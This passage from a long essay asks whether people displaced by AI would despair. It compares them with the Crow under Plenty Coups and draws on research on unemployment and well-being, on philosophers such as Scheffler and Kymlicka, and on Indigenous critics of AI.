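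Still, money clearly helped only where people kept their work, and it did least for the refugees, who had no work. This is a loose pattern from a few cases that differ in many other ways, and the American trial doesn't fit it well, because most of its recipients kept working without lasting gain. Even so, the pattern suggests that the parents would be comfortable and perhaps a little flat, with the father more at risk than the mother. They would be unlikely to despair as Pearson describes, at least while they had each other, their friends and enough money to do things.

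Their son worries me more than the parents do, one might say, and the evidence on him is the weakest. 

### Whether people would keep what they have

The example assumes that the $120,000 keeps coming and keeps its value.

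## No human culture left outside the loss

A family that lives on monthly payments depends on whoever sends them, as the Crow depended on the agents who handed out rations. But the Crow could do something about their dependence because their rulers were human beings, whom they could study, bargain with, marry and sometimes persuade. They also used the culture that had destroyed their old life to build a new one. If AI displaced everyone, no human society would remain outside the loss.

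### The chickadee

When Plenty Coups was nine, he spent a few days alone in the woods, as was the custom for Crow boys, and had a dream. A storm knocked down every tree in a forest except one, where a chickadee lived. The Crow respected the chickadee because it listened to others and changed course. Shuvera's *The Chickadee Dream* quotes a description of the bird as "least in strength but strongest of mind" among its kind. Plenty Coups told the elders his dream, and Yellow-Bear, the wisest of them, thought it meant that the buffalo would vanish and white men would take over the country. He said the tribes that fought the whites had all lost, but the Crow might keep their land if they listened as the chickadee did.

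Linderman wrote this down about seventy years later, after everything in the dream had happened, so Plenty Coups may have remembered it as clearer than it was. But the Crow acted on the idea while they still had buffalo. In 1876, 135 Crow warriors scouted for General George Crook against the Sioux, according to Krieg's *Chief Plenty Coups* (1966).

The plan required people the Crow could learn from. In August 1883 a Senate subcommittee visited the reservation, and Plenty Coups told it that his people wanted houses, farms and cattle. A senator asked why they should also get rations when white farmers did not. Plenty Coups answered that the Crow didn't know anything about farming yet. By 1885 a Billings newspaper admired the "monster potatoes" he brought to town. In 1890 he told a tribal council that cattlemen who grazed their herds on Crow land should hire half Crow and half white hands, pay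 them the same, and teach the Crow how white men worked.

He gave similar advice about schooling. Charles Taylor's review in The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying, "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again." Montana Mint's *Educator sees hope in new generation of Native students* (2018) has another version, "With education you are the white man's equal." His exact words are uncertain, but his policy is clear because he acted on it.

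In 1910 Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana introduced a bill to open what remained of the Crow reservation to homesteaders. Plenty Coups wanted educated young men who knew the law, according to the National Park Service's *Chief Plenty Coups*, and he sent for Robert Yellowtail. Yellowtail had gone to a reservation boarding school at age four, where the staff punished children harshly for keeping up Crow ways. He later earned a law degree from the University of Chicago by correspondence. He told an interviewer quoted by the Montana Historical Society that he studied law because the government's handling of Indian affairs disgusted him. In 1917 Yellowtail made a four-hour final argument, and the Crow kept their land.

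### Teachers, but not equals

Yellowtail's education let him argue against senators as their equal, because the main thing that had separated a Crow boy from a white lawyer was training. AI could easily replace his teachers, since a patient tutor that knows every subject would do better than the boarding schools and would not hit students for speaking Crow. But training can't close the gap between a person and an AI system that can learn whatever she learns, and learn it faster.

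Even for the Crow, equality came slowly. In a 1928 speech giving part of his farm to the public as a park, Plenty Coups said the Great Spirit seemed to love his white children most, since he had never shown the Crow how to do so many wonderful things. Krieg detects some disappointment in the speech. Forty years of farming and schools had not closed the gap between two peoples with the same natural abilities, although the government had taken much of the land and money that might have helped. People who trailed behind machines would have less reason to expect their grandchildren to catch up.

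One objection is that few people need to match the strongest party. Most Crow never argued a case, and it was enough that Yellowtail argued for them. Displaced people could rely on AI lawyers in the same way, and everyone could have one.

The Crow had already tried relying on others to read documents for them. In the winter of 1884–85, most of their chiefs agreed to lease the reservation to a syndicate of Colorado stockmen for very little money. At a later hearing, most of them testified that they had not understood the terms and that someone had threatened to cut off their rations if they refused. Plenty Coups sent word that he too had been deceived into signing. A person who can't follow what her AI adviser has drafted is in much the same position as those chiefs, though her adviser may be more honest than theirs. Schooling might still teach her enough to notice a bad bargain, but that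 is a smaller ambition than Plenty Coups had for the young, and it might not make anyone feel they had a place in the new order.

Learning was one of several ways into the outside culture, and marriage was another. The American Indian College Fund's *Battle of the Little Bighorn as Part of Identity* (2026) reprints advice, passed on by the Crow elder Joseph Medicine Crow, that the Crow should protect the newcomers and give them their daughters as wives, so that the children would grow up to be leaders. Many white men married into the tribe, and Krieg says most did so because they preferred the Crow way of life to a white farmer's. It is hard to imagine an equivalent with AI. People form attachments to chatbots, but these attachments produce no children who belong to both sides and can speak for one to the other.

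### Allies and courts

The Colorado lease failed because white people disagreed with one another. The Billings Board of Trade campaigned against it, and the local stockmen, who presumably did not want a big competitor next door, were delighted when the government refused to confirm it. Plenty Coups thanked his "good friends" in Billings and said he was coming to trade. He was powerless against the settlers as a whole, but he could side with some of them against others.

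Being heard did not always change the outcome. Plenty Coups ended his testimony to the senators in 1883 by saying that he did not want the government to move the Crow Agency, its local headquarters. The government had already decided to move it, and builders were at work on the new site. Yellowtail, who won in 1917, lost his fight against a dam on the Bighorn River after the Second World War, although the tribal council had voted eight to one against it. The government paid $5 million for the dam, the land and all future proceeds, according to the National Park Service's *Robert Yellowtail*, and then named the dam after him.

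But sometimes the outsiders kept their word, even if it took a long time. In 1868 the United States promised the Crow that they could go on hunting on unoccupied land outside their reservation. SCOTUSblog's *Court rejects issue preclusion in affirming Crow Tribe's treaty hunting right* (2019) reports that when Wyoming convicted a Crow man, Clayvin Herrera, of breaking state hunting laws, the Supreme Court ruled that the promise still held. The anthropologist Wade Davis gives a larger example in *Last of Their Kind* (Scientific American). In 1991 Colombia granted land rights to the Indigenous peoples of its northwest Amazon, and he says that one of them, the Barasana, have flourished since.

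If AI displacement is peaceful, human courts and parliaments will still exist at first. Rivalries between AI companies and between governments will continue too, and a group of people might play one rival against another, as Plenty Coups did. The Crow could offer scouts, grazing land, trade and, later, votes. Displaced people would start with much more, including property and the right to vote governments out. Their position would weaken if those who run the economy stopped needing them as customers or fearing their votes, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. The Crow also gained from officials who felt bound by an old promise. Whether AI systems that handle most government business would feel bound by such promises, or behave as if they did, depends on how people build them.

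### Witnesses

Outsiders also carried the Crow's story to people who had never met them. Linderman published Plenty Coups's account in English, which millions of people could read. Time's *Aborigine*, a review of the book, reprinted the remark that nothing happened after the buffalo went away and praised Plenty Coups for telling his young men to enlist when the United States went to war with Germany. The headline shows how strange he remained to many of the magazine's readers. Still, the remark reached Lear through a lecture and then Linderman's book, and Lear told the University of Notre Dame that he thought Plenty Coups had wanted to start a conversation without knowing who his readers would be.

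Plenty Coups kept every important letter and paper that came to him. After his death, visitors to his house found them in a cheap suitcase. They included letters from senators and lawyers about Crow affairs, and an 1887 note in which the commander of Fort Custer certified that he was trustworthy and could leave the reservation.

A lack of witnesses would be the least of the problems AI displacement would bring. People already record their lives in more detail than Linderman could have, and AI systems can transcribe and translate what they say. Humans would survive, and some born later would be curious to read about what it was like. Linderman's book found such readers among the Crow themselves. According to Charter Books' *Plenty-coups*, two members of the Crow Nation wrote the introduction to a new edition. But an outside witness can also be shocked. Someone whose own life has not changed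 can see that another's has, while people who all adapt together may forget what changed. Old recordings might partly make up for this.

### Moving into another culture

In the 1990s, two philosophers disagreed about how bad it is for people who cannot save their own way of life to have to live in someone else's. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian, argued in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that freedom means choosing among options, and that a person's culture provides those options and makes them worth choosing. He wanted states to protect the languages and institutions of minorities such as Indigenous peoples and the Québécois. He admitted that people can move to another culture, but compared this to taking a vow of poverty. Some people choose it and live well, but nobody should have to. He thought how hard the move is depends on the person's age, how gradual the change is, and how similar the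 two cultures are in language and history.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, disputed this kind of argument in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). He agreed that people need meaningful options, but denied that they must all come from one culture. He described someone in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, wears clothes made in Korea, listens to Verdi on Japanese equipment and practices Buddhist meditation. Such people are not confused or unhappy, he said, so living within a single culture can't be a human need. He also thought that protecting a culture can freeze it, whereas healthy cultures borrow all the time.

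The Crow case partly supports both Waldron and Kymlicka. Plenty Coups borrowed wheat, cattle, work clothes and the law, though unlike Waldron's San Franciscan he borrowed after a loss. Taylor points out that Plenty Coups did not simply adopt the white man's idea of courage. The chickadee already had meaning for the Crow, and boys already sought visions, so learning from strangers became a Crow practice. Hill (2020), in *Education Is Your Most Powerful Weapon*, finds that culture and identity still shape what the Crow Nation expects of students who return from college. Davis makes the same point about the Haida, who did not stop being Haida when they traded the dugout canoe for the motorboat. He thinks domination threatens cultures, while change and technology do not. Kymlicka can accept all this, since the Crow also had a reservation, a tribal government and, eventually, courts that protected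 them.

By Kymlicka's standards, a culture made by AI systems would be unusually easy to move into. It would use people's own languages and history, might arrive gradually, and could adapt to each newcomer. Waldron's argument makes it look even better, because it would offer each person songs, recipes and philosophies from everywhere. But in the world Waldron describes, other people keep each of those traditions going. Someone in China cooks the food every day and would notice if it were wrong. If AI systems supplied everything, Waldron's San Franciscan could still enjoy the meal, but there might be no cooks left who argued over how to make it.

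Kymlicka and Waldron also assume that a newcomer can take up a position in the culture she joins. An immigrant who learns the language can become a nurse, a shop owner or a judge. In a culture that AI systems mostly produce, people would have plenty to enjoy but fewer positions to fill. If the Rohingya experiment is a guide, still being able to do things for one another would matter more to people than having a rich culture around them.

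Dead cultures, such as that of ancient Greece, could fill some of the gap by teaching us, though they can't hire us or take our side in court. Blog of the APA's *Great Humanists Care about the People Facing Them* describes lectures in which Lear argued that when people's world is shaken, the humanities let them see how others have sought a good life, and that meeting an exemplary person, even in a book, can show what is possible. AI tutors could make it much easier to learn from these cultures.

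### People who live after us

The outside culture also offered a kind of future, since Crow children would grow up in a society that would go on existing. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people rely on the future far more than they realize. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die. He asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. In another scenario, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but humans have become infertile, so the people now alive will be the last.

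Scheffler expects that many people in these situations would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher would have little reason to work on a treatment that was decades away. Scheffler thinks the effect would spread to activities that don't obviously aim at the future, such as scholarship and art, and perhaps to ordinary pleasures. The infertility scenario is more surprising because nobody's friends or children die young in it. If people would still despair, then the existence of strangers who have not yet been born matters to them more than they suppose.

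This is a conjecture about feelings, and not all the philosophers who commented on it in the same book agreed. Harry Frankfurt thought that music and friendship, for instance, would keep their value for people who knew humanity was ending. Susan Wolf suggested that such people could still find reason to care for one another, and so recover some of their sense that things mattered.

Taken literally, Scheffler's argument does not apply to AI displacement, because humans survive and go on having children. The cancer researcher will still have future patients, but they won't need her. Someone who despairs of being useful may take some comfort in knowing that people will be healthy after she is gone, a comfort she could not have in either of Scheffler's scenarios.

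But Scheffler also explains why later people matter to us, and this part of his argument does carry over. We value many things as members of a line of people who received them and will hand them on. Survival does not guarantee that the line will continue. The Crow outlived their wars, but Plenty Coups still had no one to whom he could pass on the life of a warrior. Under AI displacement, whether people had heirs in this sense would depend on their project. A songwriter needs only later people who sing, and a family that keeps up a festival needs only grandchildren who enjoy it. A woman who spends her life reforming her city's courts needs successors with the power to run them. If humans were comfortable but had lost most of their influence, only the songwriter and the family could expect heirs. So if Scheffler is right, people who work on institutions would be the most discouraged. They are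 a narrower group than "everyone", but an important one because they are the people most likely to protect human influence.

### Human faculties

The Crow lost their old concepts but kept the ability to make new ones. The editors of The Point fear that AI could damage that ability. They say an outsider could see the end of the old Crow life as a loss that came with progress, though this is disputable. AI's defenders often mention such past trade-offs, but the editors call the analogy misleading. Some technology founders hope that people will merge with machines. The editors think humanity would then give up intellect, imagination and practical reasoning, which every society needs to have shared concepts at all. So in the worst case, even radical hope might be impossible.

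If they are right, the lack of an outside culture would be far more serious, because nobody would be left to teach people to think again. But the argument treats two ways of losing the ability to think as one. People might alter their own minds, as the enthusiasts for merging propose, and we can learn nothing about that from colonial cases. Or they might stop practicing because machines do the thinking for them. The second seems more likely in the near future and is easier to reverse, because each child is born able to learn what the parents neglected.

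The history of Polynesian navigation suggests what it takes to reverse such a loss. Davis describes how navigators found islands by reading the stars and the ocean swells, without instruments or writing. By the twentieth century, nobody in Hawaii knew how to do this. When Hawaiians built a voyaging canoe, the Hōkūleʻa, and sailed it to Tahiti in 1976, they had to ask Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, to guide them. A young Hawaiian, Nainoa Thompson, then worked out for himself much of how to navigate by the stars, partly in a planetarium, and persuaded Piailug to train him. In 1980 Thompson guided the canoe to Tahiti.

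The Hawaiians had lost the skill but not the capacity to learn it, and they recovered it within a few years. But they needed a teacher from Satawal, where people had never stopped practicing it. This supports the editors' proposal to protect places without AI, such as reading groups in the Catskills that ban digital devices, as training grounds and not just refuges. Such places could do for everyone else what Satawal did for Hawaii if enough people go to them and they teach outsiders.

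### AI as an heir

Others think that human culture already has a successor. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our descendants, and that we could take pride in them when they called themselves that. The idea is stronger now because today's language models learn from an enormous body of human writing. On this view, even if humans neglected faculties like imagination and reasoning, those faculties would continue in systems that people built from their own writing.

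A model can preserve a great deal and teach it to anyone who asks. The planetarium helped Thompson, and an AI tutor with every surviving record of the old voyages would presumably have helped him more. The modest view that AI can look after a culture and hand it back seems right to me, or at least I know of no good argument against it.

Even so, a model inherits only what someone recorded. Plenty Coups told Linderman only part of what the elders said about his dream, which was Yellow-Bear's interpretation. A model that learns about the Crow from books gets only that interpretation, in a white writer's English. Davis says that linguists consider half of the world's 7,000 languages endangered, and many of them have little writing. A model would not inherit most of what their speakers know.

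The stronger claim is that AI would carry human culture on in our place. But an heir normally takes over when someone dies, and in AI displacement the previous owners would still be alive to see it. The closest Crow experience was seeing Americans keep parts of Crow culture, such as the shields and clothing in museums. The museums preserved things that later mattered to the Crow, but Yellowtail took no comfort in having a dam he had fought named after him. The phrase "counting coups" came back to life in Chicago because a Crow leader said it to a Crow curator and the others there understood him. A machine might use the phrase just as aptly, but it would mean little until people who cared about the old meaning agreed that it fit.

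On Scheffler's argument, later people matter to us because they will value things, but nobody knows whether AI systems value anything. Future systems might, and then someone who had feared that her work would end with her might reasonably be glad to have them as readers, much as Plenty Coups was willing to talk to Linderman. She would be glad for the work's sake, but her own life would be no fuller. The heir view addresses a worry about what will become of human culture, whereas most of the despair that observers have described in colonized peoples was about how to live in the present.

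On balance, having no outside culture makes despair more likely. It would not determine whether people's activities lose their point, but people who had lost their place would have fewer ways to find another. The Crow could become farmers and lawyers because settlers had already made those roles and a trained Crow could fill them. Teachers, records and descendants would remain, as would peoples who have been through something similar, and this makes the effect smaller. When Lear first spoke at the tribal college on the Crow reservation, an elder interrupted to ask who his people were, and he answered that he was Jewish. The elders then asked how the Jews had survived, because they weren't sure the Crow would still exist in fifty years. People displaced by AI might ask the Crow the same question.

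## Loss shared by everyone instead of one people

The Crow lost their way of life while the people around them kept theirs. Families on the reservation lived on rations while settlers prospered on former Crow land. If AI displaced everyone, people who lost their way of life would not have to watch others keep theirs.

A loss can be easier to bear when everyone shares it, because people are less likely to be blamed for it and can seek a remedy together. But then nobody is unaffected and able to help. Economists have found signs of both the relief and the harm among people who lose their jobs.

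### Unemployment where it is common

Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, and lower income explains only part of the difference. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), the economist Andrew Clark tested whether some of the rest comes from breaking the social norm that adults should work. If it does, unemployment should hurt less where many people are out of work. Clark used seven waves of the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same people every year. He measured well-being with the GHQ-12, twelve questions about problems such as strain and lost sleep.

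Unemployed people in Clark's data felt better when more people in their region were out of work, and when their partner or others in their household were. The effect was much stronger for men. The result for partners is surprising, because a couple without a wage has less to live on and nobody at home who can help. People with jobs often felt worse when those around them were unemployed, according to the 2001 version of the paper.

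In *Staying Down with the Joneses* (2021), Howley and Knight studied much smaller areas, English neighborhoods of about 1,500 people, using 227,785 survey responses from 2009 to 2018. On a 36-point scale of psychological well-being, unemployed people scored 1.86 points below employed people in the neighborhoods where the fewest adults were out of work (4 percent). Where the most were out of work (56 percent), the estimated gap was only 0.52 points. The pattern was clear for men but not for women, and stronger among people over 45. Howley and Knight think unemployment is less shameful when neighbors are also unemployed, because people judge themselves against those who live nearby. But very few neighborhoods come near 56 percent, and that figure includes people who can't work because they are ill, disabled or caring for someone.

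Hajdu and Hajdu (2024), in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well‐being disadvantage of the unemployed?*, used the European Social Survey and found that the gap in satisfaction between unemployed and employed people was wider, not narrower, when regional unemployment was higher. Their 2020 working paper covers 130,264 people in 137 regions of 19 countries. After allowing for income, unemployed people were almost one point less satisfied than employed people on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap was about 0.26 points wider when a region's unemployment rate was ten percentage points higher.

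The studies disagree partly because they use different methods. If one region pays generous unemployment benefits, its unemployed people will be happier, and its unemployment rate may also be higher because they can take longer to find a job. A simple comparison would then suggest that they were happier because more people around them were unemployed, when the benefits were the cause. Hajdu and Hajdu therefore allowed the effect of unemployment to differ between regions and looked at what happened as each region's own rate changed. When they used the more common method on the same data, they found almost no effect in either direction. Howley and Knight had only one measurement for each neighborhood, so their result is open to this objection.

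Both sides could still be partly right. High unemployment makes it harder to find a job, but it may also weaken the norm that an unemployed person breaks. In *Regional Unemployment and Norm-Induced Effects on Life Satisfaction*, Chadi (2011) tried to separate these effects in German data from 1999 to 2009. He distinguished being unemployed from living in a household on means-tested benefits. He also measured the strength of the norm against living off others separately from the unemployment rate, for example using the share of people in a region who thought their social security contributions were too high.

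By his estimates, being unemployed lowered people's life satisfaction by about 0.4 points where 4 percent were unemployed, and by more than 0.6 points where 20 percent were. Living on benefits lowered it by almost 0.3 points in Bavaria, where the norm was strong, but had no effect in Bremen, where the norm was weak. Stutzer and Lalive (2004), in *The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-being*, similarly found that unemployed people in Switzerland lost more satisfaction where the norm was stronger, which they measured by how many voters in an area wanted to cut unemployment benefits.

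AI displacement would push both effects to an extreme. Nobody could call a person lazy for lacking a job that doesn't exist, but she couldn't hope to get one either. Some evidence suggests that the loss of hope would matter less with time. In Hajdu and Hajdu's data, high unemployment made things worse for job seekers and hardly affected people who weren't looking for work, although the difference could be due to chance. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2010), in *Boon or bane?*, found that regional unemployment strongly hurt German men with good job prospects, while unemployed men with poor prospects suffered less from it or even felt better. A general loss of work may therefore be hardest on people who still expect to find some.

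In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb report that long-unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they officially retired. Their explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If AI meant that nobody was expected to work, much of the shame of unemployment might disappear. But pensioners can usually look back on work they did, which a 20-year-old could not.

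All these results come from societies where most adults worked or expected to work. The comfort may also fail when many people lose their jobs at once. In *Well-being and unemployment during the Great Recession* (2020), a study of British local districts, the norm no longer affected well-being in high-unemployment districts during the recession.

### Whether people would act together

A common loss might also bring people together. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray argued from six studies with 3,312 participants that robots could make the differences between human groups seem smaller. In the first study, people who were more anxious about robot workers tended to be less anxious about human outsiders. In later studies, participants reminded of the growing robot workforce showed less prejudice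 than others, were more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives, and paid different groups more equally in a simulated economy. The last two studies suggested that the reminder worked by strengthening people's sense that all humans belong to one group.

Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year, in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*. Their 12 studies covered 31,581 people and included American and European surveys going back to 1986. People who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. In an experiment about layoffs, automation made participants more inclined to discriminate against immigrant workers. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) also found that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more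 likely to vote for the radical right.

These findings may be compatible. Robots can remind people of what humans have in common, but also that there are fewer jobs to go around, and AI displacement would do both. The evidence for hostility seems more relevant to me because it includes decades of surveys and votes, whereas Jackson and colleagues mostly measured attitudes just after reminding people about robots. Competition for jobs might end once there were none left, but people could still fight over who was entitled to the payments that replaced wages.

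Shared loss also doesn't guarantee that people will act together. When the factory in Marienthal closed, most of the town's families lost their income at about the same time, so nobody could treat unemployment as one family's failure. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, who studied the town in the early 1930s, found that people took less part in politics and clubs than before. Borrowing from the workers' library fell by about half, although people had more time to read and no longer had to pay a fee. The most common attitude was resignation. The town's severe poverty might explain some of this, but a shared grievance was not enough to get people to organize.

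### The Crow also had company

The Crow's loss was more widely shared than the contrast with AI suggests. Every family on the reservation lost hunting and war at about the same time, and no young man could look down on another for failing to count coups. If people judge themselves mainly against their neighbors, as Howley and Knight think, the Crow already had most of the comfort that a shared loss can give. But Plenty Coups still said that the Crow's hearts fell to the ground.

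Truk was different because boys there lost their role while older men and young women largely kept theirs. Every day, the boys could see people in their own families who still had something to do. This is weak evidence, since Rubinstein's explanation of the suicides is uncertain, but it suggests that people compare themselves more with those closest to them than with humanity as a whole.

A loss shared by everyone would take away more support than it added. The Crow had many others who shared their loss, and they also had a society beyond the reservation that could help them and show them another way to live. People displaced by AI would have some examples to follow, since retired people and those with inherited money already live without jobs. But these people rely on others to do the necessary work, and most of them chose to stop working or had already had a working life.

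### Who would lose first

"Everyone loses together" describes the end of the process better than the years before it. A translator in Lisbon might lose her clients to AI within a year or two, while her sister, a dental nurse, keeps her job for another fifteen years and their cousin lives on shares in a company that makes AI chips. During those fifteen years, the translator would get none of the comfort of a shared loss. She would be like an unemployed person on a street where nearly everyone else goes to work, the situation in which Howley and Knight found the widest gap. By the time her sister's clinic replaces its nurses, people may think of joblessness as normal, but the translator would have spent much of her working life being asked why she doesn't retrain.

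Their cousin may never lose much. His income would rise as AI took over more work, and he could pay for whatever human company and service he liked. If a small group of owners kept their wealth and influence while everyone else lost theirs, the result would resemble colonial rule more than a loss shared by everyone. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, owners might eventually lose control too, if staying competitive meant leaving more and more decisions to AI systems. That could take decades, and it would be little comfort to the translator.

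Whether a household received a comfortable $120,000 a year would also depend on where it lived, because governments can tax companies and data centers within their borders much more easily than those abroad. A country that is home to a few dominant AI companies could pay its citizens a generous income, whereas Portugal might have to fund the translator's payments from a shrinking tax base while its businesses paid foreign companies for AI. People in poorer countries could lose both their work and their income, and face the hunger that a peaceful and prosperous version of AI displacement leaves out.

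### Indigenous writers on AI

Some writers think the losses have already started, and that Indigenous peoples are again among the first to suffer them. In *Memetic Capture*, a workshop paper from June, Sahoo (2026) argues that AI systems are displacing Indigenous cultures through "quiet marginalisation" rather than violence. The systems learn mostly from Western, English-language material online, so they have little information about cultures that pass on knowledge through speech, ceremony and particular places. As more people rely on AI to make and recommend stories, music and images, Indigenous work becomes harder to find and harder to earn a living from.

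The mechanism is plausible, but Sahoo offers no data showing that it is happening. For this part of the argument, Sahoo cites only a 2013 book about Indigenous people in cities, which predates today's generative AI. A proper test would need to measure, for instance, whether fewer people learn an Indigenous language or buy Indigenous art after AI tools become common. It would also need to account for the help that digital media have given some of these cultures, which Kulveit and colleagues emphasize.

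Sahoo also claims that because culture shapes what people want, a society whose culture drifted away from human interests might never feel that it had lost anything. The forecast of despair would then be wrong, but only because people had stopped wanting what they lost. Indigenous critics of AI are a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, because they noticed a threat to their cultures early and have protested loudly. Remembering one such loss may help a people recognize another.

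These critics mostly object to who takes what, and with whose permission. Nick Couldry, who co-wrote *Data Grab*, told Axios for *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* that collecting people's data without asking is a "deeply colonial act," since colonizers also assumed they could take whatever was there. Brian Ritchie, an AI company founder and member of the Chapleau Cree First Nation in Ontario, said he had not seen Indigenous people take part in training AI. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher, pointed out that consulting communities takes time, which companies racing their rivals don't want to spend. He added that Indigenous peoples keep some knowledge private on purpose, so feeding everything into the models would not solve the problem.

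In *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples’ Realities*, Nina Sangma, a Garo activist from India, gives the example of Tufan Chakma, an Indigenous artist from Bangladesh whose political drawings people have copied many times without permission. She fears that image generators will make this easier. She also describes governments using surveillance technology in Indigenous areas, including drones and facial recognition in the Indian state of Manipur. King (2026), in *AI is Anti-Indigenous, Emerging as the New Colonial Force*, an essay for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust in California, adds the example of data centers that companies want to build on Native land. King cites Krystal Two Bulls, an Oglala Lakota and Northern Cheyenne organizer, who calls the harm these centers cause modern-day settler colonialism.

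The Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga leaves open whether AI is a new revolution or the new colonizer. In the Stanford Humanities Center's *AI*, he describes a meeting of cultural and technical experts in New Zealand where Rangi Matamua asked that question. The participants discussed biased algorithms and who should control Māori data, but also Māori platforms and Māori AI. Whaanga wants Indigenous peoples to help decide how AI develops, so that it serves their languages and knowledge.

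These writers argue that the AI case also involves dispossession and lack of consent. An office worker in Chicago may keep everything she owns when AI takes over her job, while a community next to a proposed data center may lose water or land. The peaceful scenario therefore describes only some people's future, even if no government ever uses force.

### The objection to saying "we"

Many non-Indigenous people who use the colonial precedent write that machines may do to "us" what Europeans did to Indigenous peoples. Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar, and K. Wayne Yang criticized a similar use of colonial language in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012). They argued that decolonization means giving back Indigenous land and life, and that using the word for other kinds of improvement removes that demand. They also described "settler moves to innocence," ways settlers relieve their guilt without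 giving anything up. One is to call every kind of oppression colonization, because if everyone is colonized, it seems that no one is a settler.

For example, an accountant in Billings who says that AI will colonize humanity is comparing herself to the Crow while living on land that the 1851 Fort Laramie treaty recognized as theirs. Her fear may be reasonable, but the comparison lets her claim their suffering without asking what she gained from it.

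Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, has made a related objection to how people write about climate change. In *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), he argues that Indigenous peoples have already suffered, under colonial rule, many of the horrors that others expect from a hotter planet, such as ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural breakdown. Their ancestors might have regarded the present as a dystopia. Stories that put the catastrophe in the future leave out the people already living after one. Whyte has also written about how such people respond, including the Little River Band of Ottawa Indians' work to restore lake sturgeon in Michigan.

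His objection applies to some of the writing on AI. An essay that quotes Plenty Coups on the buffalo and then discusses what "we" could lose can leave the impression that the Crow ceased to exist in 1930. Readers who know the Crow only from such an essay won't learn about Yellowtail, or about the Crow man whose hunting rights the Supreme Court upheld in 2019.

A defender of the comparison can answer that it doesn't require equal suffering. Lear argues that acts lose their sense when the way of life around them ends, and this could happen to people who have suffered no injustice, or even to people who have committed one. The defender can drop the word "colonized" and say that displaced workers may resemble the Crow in this one respect. This seems to me a good answer to Tuck and Yang, provided the defender also says how the two cases differ. But an account that omits the injustice may leave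 out much of what made the Crow suffer.

Indigenous writers also extend the comparison beyond their own peoples. King says that AI colonialism has spread and now threatens the whole working class, not only Indigenous people. Sangma ends her essay by warning that "we" will soon be "outsmarted out of existence" if we aren't careful, and she seems to mean all of humanity. Neither uses the wider "we" to hide who has already lost. King tells readers to look to Indigenous leaders for ways to resist, whereas the accountant's version gives them nothing to do.

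A defender can answer Whyte by treating Indigenous peoples as people to learn from today. Lear partly did this when he spoke with the Crow on their reservation and later attended the Chicago ceremony. Writers on AI could go further by asking which of a people's responses to their loss worked, and for whom.

The forecast of despair is roughly the same even if everyone shares the loss. Having others in the same position can relieve the shame of being without work, but the Crow had that too, and AI would displace people at different times. A dental nurse who loses her job when hardly anyone works may feel little shame about it, but her sister, a translator who lost hers much earlier, would already have felt it for fifteen years.

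## Gradual change and consent

The dental nurse in Lisbon would have fifteen years to watch AI take over other people's work before it took over hers. By then she would probably be using it herself, by choice, because it was useful. The Crow had much less time and choice.

A people can have one of these advantages, gradual change or consent, without the other. Around the year 1000, Icelanders quarreled over whether to become Christian, and both sides agreed to accept the ruling of the pagan lawspeaker Thorgeir. He ruled for Christianity but let people go on sacrificing to the old gods in private. Iceland changed its religion in one summer by agreement, although the king of Norway was holding some Icelanders hostage at the time. By contrast, a language can disappear over a century without anybody deciding to give it up.

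### Slow losses

Few people mourn the English of Geoffrey Chaucer, who died in 1400. In *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, the computer scientist Davis (2026) points out that it was as different from any current language as many of the languages activists now try to save, and he asks in earnest whether we should weep for it. One reason few people do is that no generation ever lacked a language. Children could always talk to their grandparents, and new words replaced the ones they dropped.

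Immigrants to the United States lost their languages faster, usually within a few generations. According to Mufwene's *Language Endangerment*, Dutch, German and Swedish died out there as everyday languages because English gave people access to the colonial and later the national economy. German also declined when states banned it from schools during the First World War. But the immigrants' great-grandchildren could do everything in English that their ancestors had done in German.

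Farming declined in a similar way. The share of American workers who farmed fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to about 2 percent in 2000. Much of the decline happened because children left for towns while their parents went on farming. Distress was worst when adults lost farms they had meant to keep, as many Midwestern families did in the debt crisis of the 1980s.

In these cases, most adults could carry on until they retired, and their children had somewhere else to go. On Truk, most adults could also carry on, but young men had no adult work to take up. Slow AI displacement could look more like Truk than like the American countryside. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series summarized in Woodhouse's *The Slow Way*, predicts that firms will replace entry-level workers first and then move up the hierarchy to the chief executive. People at the top would have years to prepare, while a 22-year-old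 looking for a first job would have none.

Advance warning may not help the young much either. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in any skill that AI seems likely to take over. A student who thinks machines will soon read X-rays better than doctors has little reason to spend ten years becoming a radiologist. If enough students think so, hospitals run short of radiologists and have to buy the machines. The warning would then lead people to give up the old occupation sooner, without having found a new one.

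Slow change can also stop people from noticing a loss. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so nobody noticed the full decline. Loren McClenachan later measured one decline using photographs of tourists with their catches in Key West, Florida. The average trophy fish weighed about 20 kilograms in the 1950s and 2.3 kilograms in 2007, yet customers were still paying roughly the same for a fishing trip after adjusting for inflation.

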